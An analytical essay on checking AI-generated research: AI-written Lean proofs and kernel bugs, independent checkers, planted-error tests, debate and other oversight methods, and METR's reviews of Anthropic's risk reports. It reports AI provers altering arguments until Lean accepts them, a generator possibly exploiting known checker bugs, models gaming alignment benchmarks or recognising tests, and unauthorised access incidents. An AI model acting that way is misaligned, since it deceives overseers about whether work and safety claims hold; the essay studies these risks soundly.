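Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough that a computer can check every step. A small program called the *kernel* checks each proof by applying the same fixed rules of logic, whoever wrote it. The kernel has no training data, so an AI can write the proof without sharing any weights with the kernel.

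In October 2026 the company Axiom published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how its staff directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce about 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed 34 noteworthy departures from the published record that had to be resolved. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues say they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one.

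The kernel can't check whether the theorem's statement is the one people had in mind, so somebody needs to read the statement, though not all 43.1 million lines. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a small example. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version stated for all natural numbers is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

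A mathematician who knows Lean would spot that mistake in a two-line statement, but Axiom's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. The mathematician behind Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. In that mathematician's view, the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom managed to prove it. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and no proof should pass. But a definition that let too many groups onto the list would make the theorem weaker and easier to prove, and the kernel would still accept the proof.

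The phrase "checked in Lean" can also mislead when the code covers something other than the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. According to Xena, the code for about 38 of those results didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries.

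An AI translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They show that OpenAI's Lean proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, doesn't correspond to the written one. A correct statement and a valid Lean proof are still enough to establish the theorem, but the Lean check doesn't verify the written argument. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That is a worst-case result, and a person can often settle what a particular statement means by reading it.

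#### When the kernel is wrong

In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that Lean's kernel had skipped a check on part of a definition. Nanoda, a separately written checker, examined that part but had an unrelated bug and also accepted the false proof. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the kernel because its code for such definitions was ported from the kernel's.

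Nanoda's bug had been public for about a week, and Kumar couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the report. Two checkers with unrelated bugs protect well against accidents, but less well against a generator that searches for something both will accept.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) took the sceptical view that no independent checker was known to have caught such an error after the main kernel had missed it. Two days later, de Moura reported something close to such a case. OpenAI had helped to search the kernel for bugs with an AI specialised in cybersecurity, and nanoda caught every further mistake the search found. Nobody had relied on a false theorem in those cases, but they show that a second checker adds some protection.

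Lean's developers have since added a checker called con-leche, which Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) says that the official kernel checked this proof. In principle, a bug in the official kernel could have let through a false proof about con-leche. But Claude's proof would have had to run into such a bug, and the ones found that summer could be reached only by a technique that avoids Lean's normal front end. Joachim Breitner, who supervised the work, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug without being asked. Breitner also used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language and then proved the translation faithful, so a compiler error in one language is unlikely to affect both versions. When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis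 appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

#### How much of alignment can be proved

Very little alignment research can currently be expressed as a formal proof. A proof needs an exact statement, and nobody has written one for "this model won't deceive the people who use it". A proof about how a network's weights respond to certain inputs wouldn't show which inputs the model will receive. An overall safety assessment is a probability estimate, so a kernel could check the arithmetic but not the numbers that go into it.

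The software around a model is a better candidate for formal proof. Someone could prove, for example, that a program for isolating a model never opens a forbidden network connection. But Anthropic traced its four cases of unauthorised access to a misconfiguration in tests from a single outside partner, so a proof about the isolation software would have helped only if it had covered that configuration.

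### New measurements, hidden tests and open data

Outsiders could overturn claims about the A-Lab and MatterGen crystals because the teams had published X-ray patterns and the competing explanations predicted different patterns. A new measurement can also expose a false claim if the result would differ depending on whether the claim is true. The measurement doesn't depend on the generator's weights or training data, but people can still interpret the result with the same mistaken assumptions.

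Publishing data makes a check possible but doesn't ensure that anyone does it. Anyone can test OpenAI's Lean files, but Xena reports that by mid-November nobody had done so systematically for many of them. Checking can also require a lot of computer memory. When Anthropic asked the mathematician behind the Xena blog to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent the mathematician a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Borrowing the hardware makes the check only mildly dependent on Anthropic, because anyone else with a large enough computer can repeat the calculation.

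A hidden test costs less than a new experiment, but it becomes less reliable as a laboratory uses it to compare more methods. Suppose a laboratory tests 50 methods on 400 hidden questions, and each method has a true accuracy of 50%. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If the methods' errors are independent, the highest-scoring method will score about 5.6 points above its true accuracy. A laboratory that uses the test to choose the best method therefore needs another hidden test to measure that method's accuracy.

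For alignment research, the equivalent of raw X-ray data would be records of what models did, details of their training, or their weights. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that the public needs to see the evidence because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. An auditor's verdict based on secret evidence can be useful in a field with standard methods, but without such methods, other researchers need to see how the auditor reached it.

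Companies have reasons to withhold some of this evidence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some of it could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as information about computing power and training. For the public, the first reason is stronger, but an outsider can't easily tell which one applies to a particular omission.

### A second developer's model

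If another company's model does the checking, the two models don't share weights or the quirks of one company's training. They have still learned from much of the same public text, and both may work from the same faulty specification or benchmark. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so which company made the second model is a poor guide to how much it will add.

A set of results with known errors is a better guide to choosing a second checker. Suppose a laboratory has 200 flawed results, and its current checker misses 40 of them. The laboratory then tries two possible second checkers on all 200.

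| Second checker | Flaws missed out of 200 | Flaws missed by both checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer's newer model | 30 | 24 |
| Another developer's model | 50 | 15 |

The newer model is more accurate, but the other developer's model would leave fewer errors in the accepted work. The laboratory should also measure how often each model rejects sound results, since a model that rejects everything would catch every flaw.

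Only the 40 flaws that the first checker missed show what the second one adds. The other developer's model catches 25 of them, or about 63%, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points. A better first checker means the laboratory needs more flawed results for the comparison. If it misses only 2% of flaws, the laboratory needs about 2,000 flawed results to get 40 misses.

### People who haven't read the AI's verdict

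A human reviewer can add a check that doesn't rely on any model's weights, but much of the benefit may be lost if the reviewer starts from the AI's conclusions. The planned Alignment journal intends to show reviewers an AI report only after they have submitted their own, so that the AI report can't influence their first reading. Reviewers may still have consulted another chatbot, which the journal plans to allow if they disclose it.

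The AAAI conference's 2026 trial of AI reviews gives some idea of what AI and human reviewers each contribute. The AI reviews gave no scores or recommendations, and each cost less than a dollar. In a survey with 5,834 responses, 46.6% of reviewers said the AI had caught concerns that people would struggle to catch, while 49.4% said it had missed things people would catch. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. These are opinions, so they don't show how many real errors the AI or human reviewers found.

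An AI can also comment on a review after a person has written it, which keeps the reviewer's first judgement independent. At the ICLR 2025 conference, an AI system scanned more than 20,000 reviews and privately suggested improvements to the reviewers, such as making vague comments more specific. About 27% of the reviewers who received suggestions revised their reviews, and people who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised ones 89% of the time. However, making reviews clearer doesn't necessarily help reviewers find more errors.

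### Planted errors and finished research

Researchers can find out how far to trust a verifier's approval by hiding known errors in a body of work and counting how many the verifier catches. The railway-signalling experiment did this with software faults. This method is the most direct way to measure a miss rate, and it works for people, models and combinations of the two.

A perfect score on a few planted errors shows less than one might think. If a verifier catches all *n* of them, the lowest catch rate compatible with that result at 95% confidence is

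lowest plausible catch rate = 0.05^(1/n)

For four errors this is about 47%. It takes 59 errors with no misses to reach 95%, and 299 to reach 99%.

For example, Anthropic's search of 481 million records found all four incidents that it already knew about. By this formula, the search could still have missed about half of all such incidents. Even that estimate assumes that the four were typical and that knowing about them hadn't influenced the design of the search. The second assumption is doubtful because the search looked for signs of internet access, which all four incidents had in common.

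Without planted errors, one can try to estimate how many errors remain from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. If one reviewer finds 30 errors and another finds 24, including 18 of the same ones, the second has found 60% of the first one's errors. If 60% is also the second reviewer's overall catch rate, there are 24 / 0.6 = 40 errors in total. Together the two have found 36 different errors, so four remain. But this calculation assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently. If the paper also contains 20 errors that neither reviewer could detect, the overlap and the estimate of four stay the same.

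Planted errors are limited to those that people think of planting. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to find them with AI help. This would produce a wider range of errors and a record of which kinds go undetected. But if both teams use the same model, the hidden errors may be ones it can easily recognise.

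Bowkis and colleagues also propose using research finished after a model's training data ends. Researchers could give an agent the notes and code from partway through a project, ask it to continue, and compare its conclusions with those that later work supported. Researchers could also give non-experts a problem that specialists can judge reliably, and test whether a method of checking brings the non-experts closer to the specialists' answer. Both designs supply a ground truth for questions that need judgement, but they don't show how a verifier would do where a laboratory would most want to know, on questions that no specialist can answer yet.

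These are proposals rather than results, and there is little testing of this sort even for tools already on sale. The Alignment journal lists 12 AI services for reviewing papers, and its organisers know of no independent group that has systematically compared them with each other or with human reviewers. A preliminary project at the Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, found that the strongest models' ratings correlated with human ratings about as well as human ratings correlated with each other. The finding is based on only about 33 to 45 papers, and it doesn't show whether the models catch what human reviewers miss.

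### Dividing a hard judgement into easier ones

*Scalable oversight* methods help people supervise work they couldn't judge well on their own. In one method, *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. Each has an incentive to attack the weakest step in the other's argument, so the judge may have to rule on only one step. If an argument has 1,000 steps and each exchange halves the part in dispute, ten exchanges are enough to isolate a single step.

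Other methods also break a task into parts. In *recursive reward modelling*, people use models trained on easier tasks to help them evaluate a model working on a harder one. In *iterated amplification*, a person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to AI assistants, and a new model learns to imitate the combined result.

In a debate, an opposing AI looks for what the generator's account of its work leaves out, so the judge depends less on that account. But if both debaters are copies of one model, they share any error in its weights, and both may miss it. Using models from different developers should help to the extent that their errors differ.

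The Alignment journal describes a version of this idea for peer review, proposed by Allen-Zhu and Xu, in which authors and reviewers argue their cases to an AI arbitrator. They claim that following a dispute takes less ability than writing a review, just as reviewing a paper takes less than writing it. The claim is plausible, but their experiments used a single real rejection from ICLR 2025.

Bowkis and colleagues have two doubts about dividing safety assessments into smaller questions. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how relevant a particular experiment is. Dividing the assessment is still worthwhile if those questions are easier than the original, but nobody knows how often they will be.

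A more serious doubt about debate is whether the judge's answers to separate questions can be combined into an overall conclusion. Debate best suits deductive arguments, in which one false step defeats the conclusion. A safety assessment instead combines many uncertain pieces of evidence. Even if a judge correctly estimates how likely each of four studies is to be misleading, those estimates don't determine how likely all four are to be misleading at once.

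A debater could usefully object to the judge that the four studies share an assumption. The judge would then have to estimate how likely the assumption is to be false and how much that would weaken each study. No existing debate method offers a reliable way to do this.

### Training on tasks with known answers

Another approach is to train an agent only on tasks that people can mark reliably and hope that its skill carries over to tasks they can't, which is called *generalisation*. If this worked, the agent wouldn't learn to exploit the mistakes people make when judging the harder tasks, because nobody would reward it for those tasks.

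Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that must design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Developers could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. The agent might learn a lot about what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent will have learned to predict the wrong thing, and its score will not show this.

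Some people expect that training on an ever wider range of checkable tasks will be enough, and point out that models already write well even though good writing is hard to define. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can recognise good writing, so the training signal for it is reliable. That seems right about writing. It makes writing weak evidence that skills will carry over to harder judgements, but it doesn't show that they won't.

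To test whether the skill has carried over, someone has to judge the agent's performance on the hard task, which was the original difficulty. A good enough theory of generalisation could avoid this by predicting the result in advance. The alternative is a better way to judge the hard task, perhaps through debate, but the training would then rely on a method with its own problems.

Correlated evidence is a problem here too, because an agent that evaluates single studies well may be bad at combining them. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are known, for instance by asking them to estimate how likely several companies are to fail in the same year. This would at least show which agents treat related events as independent. However, the shared causes of business failures are fairly familiar, so agents that do well on such a test might not do as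 well with studies of a new AI model.

They also suggest reducing the amount of evidence to combine. An agent would write a few new papers that capture what a large body of research has found, and a second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from them. People could read the new papers closely. But the papers score well if they convey the original conclusions, whether or not those are true. If the whole body of research rests on a false assumption, the new papers could get a perfect score by repeating it.

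### Maps of shared assumptions

A *Bayesian belief network* is a diagram that shows how pieces of evidence are connected. Each point stands for something uncertain, such as "the model is dangerous" or "this test can detect deception", and arrows show what it depends on. Each point also has a table giving its probability for every state of the things it depends on. Software can then calculate how a new result changes the probabilities throughout the network. Bowkis and colleagues suggest this method, which Bloomfield and Rushby have proposed for safety cases, as a possible way to handle correlated evidence.

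The earlier example, in which ten reassuring papers shared one assumption, was a small network of this kind. After those ten papers, there was still a 5.7% chance that the model was dangerous, and further papers didn't lower it.

With the assumption on the map, a laboratory can see that it should test the assumption instead of running more of the same studies. Suppose that it has a test that the assumption always passes if it is true and passes 20% of the time if it is false. After the ten papers, there is about a 28% chance that the assumption is false. A pass lowers that to

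0.285 × 0.2 / (0.285 × 0.2 + 0.715) ≈ 7.4%

and the probability of danger falls from 5.7% to about 1.5%. One test of the shared assumption has done what no number of additional papers could.

A real safety assessment would need a much larger map of what each piece of evidence depends on. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists four separate grounds for thinking that the company's models are unlikely to have a severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behaviour. Two of them, experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, may both depend on models behaving in tests roughly as they do elsewhere, since researchers presumably judged the earlier models partly by similar tests. One limitation the report lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. A map would show how many of the four grounds would weaken together if that were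 so.

The map doesn't make the evidence more independent, and its numbers are mostly somebody's judgement. It also contains only the assumptions that someone thought to include. An AI that draws the map could omit the same assumptions it overlooked in its research. Still, an outsider can dispute a specific arrow or number more easily than a general impression that the evidence looks good.

### Outside evaluators

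A company has less influence over an outside evaluator's verdict, because the evaluator's staff don't depend on the product's success for their jobs. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

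The distinction between a conclusion and the check behind it is useful. It also means that the reassurance may not last as models become more capable. Seeing the internal report changed the reviewers' assessment, because it included examples Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

In October, Anthropic began giving a team of METR staff much more access than before, similar to an employee's. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out in November as part of a separate, longer assessment, which also used extensive internal data.

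| | October review of misalignment | November review of automated research |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Anthropic's internal risk report | A private version of the report, plus other internal data |
| What Anthropic could block | The whole review or any part of it | Information that wasn't public |
| Verdict on the risk | Probably low, but the report's evidence was inadequate | Low, but the models may have crossed an early warning threshold |

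Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, and the reviewers said they hadn't changed any conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text. In November, METR again disagreed with Anthropic on an important point. These disagreements are evidence that METR is useful as a check, because an evaluator that always approved would be of little use.

Preparing for outside scrutiny can also expose errors before the outsider has read anything, as it did with Anthropic's fourth case of unauthorised access.

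METR's team still relies on Anthropic for equipment and workspace, and Anthropic can require it to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says that evaluators should be independent and should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Anthropic can more easily interrupt work done in its offices and on its computers, though using them doesn't give anyone a financial stake in the result.

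In the longer assessment, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of AI use), which it used mostly for data analysis. The tokens were probably for Claude, in which case this outside check also depended partly on the company's own AI. That matters little for routine calculations that people can repeat, but it would matter more if Claude had decided which internal records were worth reading.

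Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR isn't a meaningful check. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges says that an accountant with ties like these would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

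The objection about authority is hard to answer, because an evaluator that a company can dismiss has less freedom than a bank regulator. The social ties are a reason to want more evaluators from different backgrounds. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture, which may help if they examine the same questions as METR. But the published disagreements are evidence against the strongest version of the argument, that METR's judgement adds nothing.

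Readers of the longer assessment also can't check whether the evidence supports its conclusion. METR worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could say that it had relied on hidden evidence, so readers at least know where they have to take its word.
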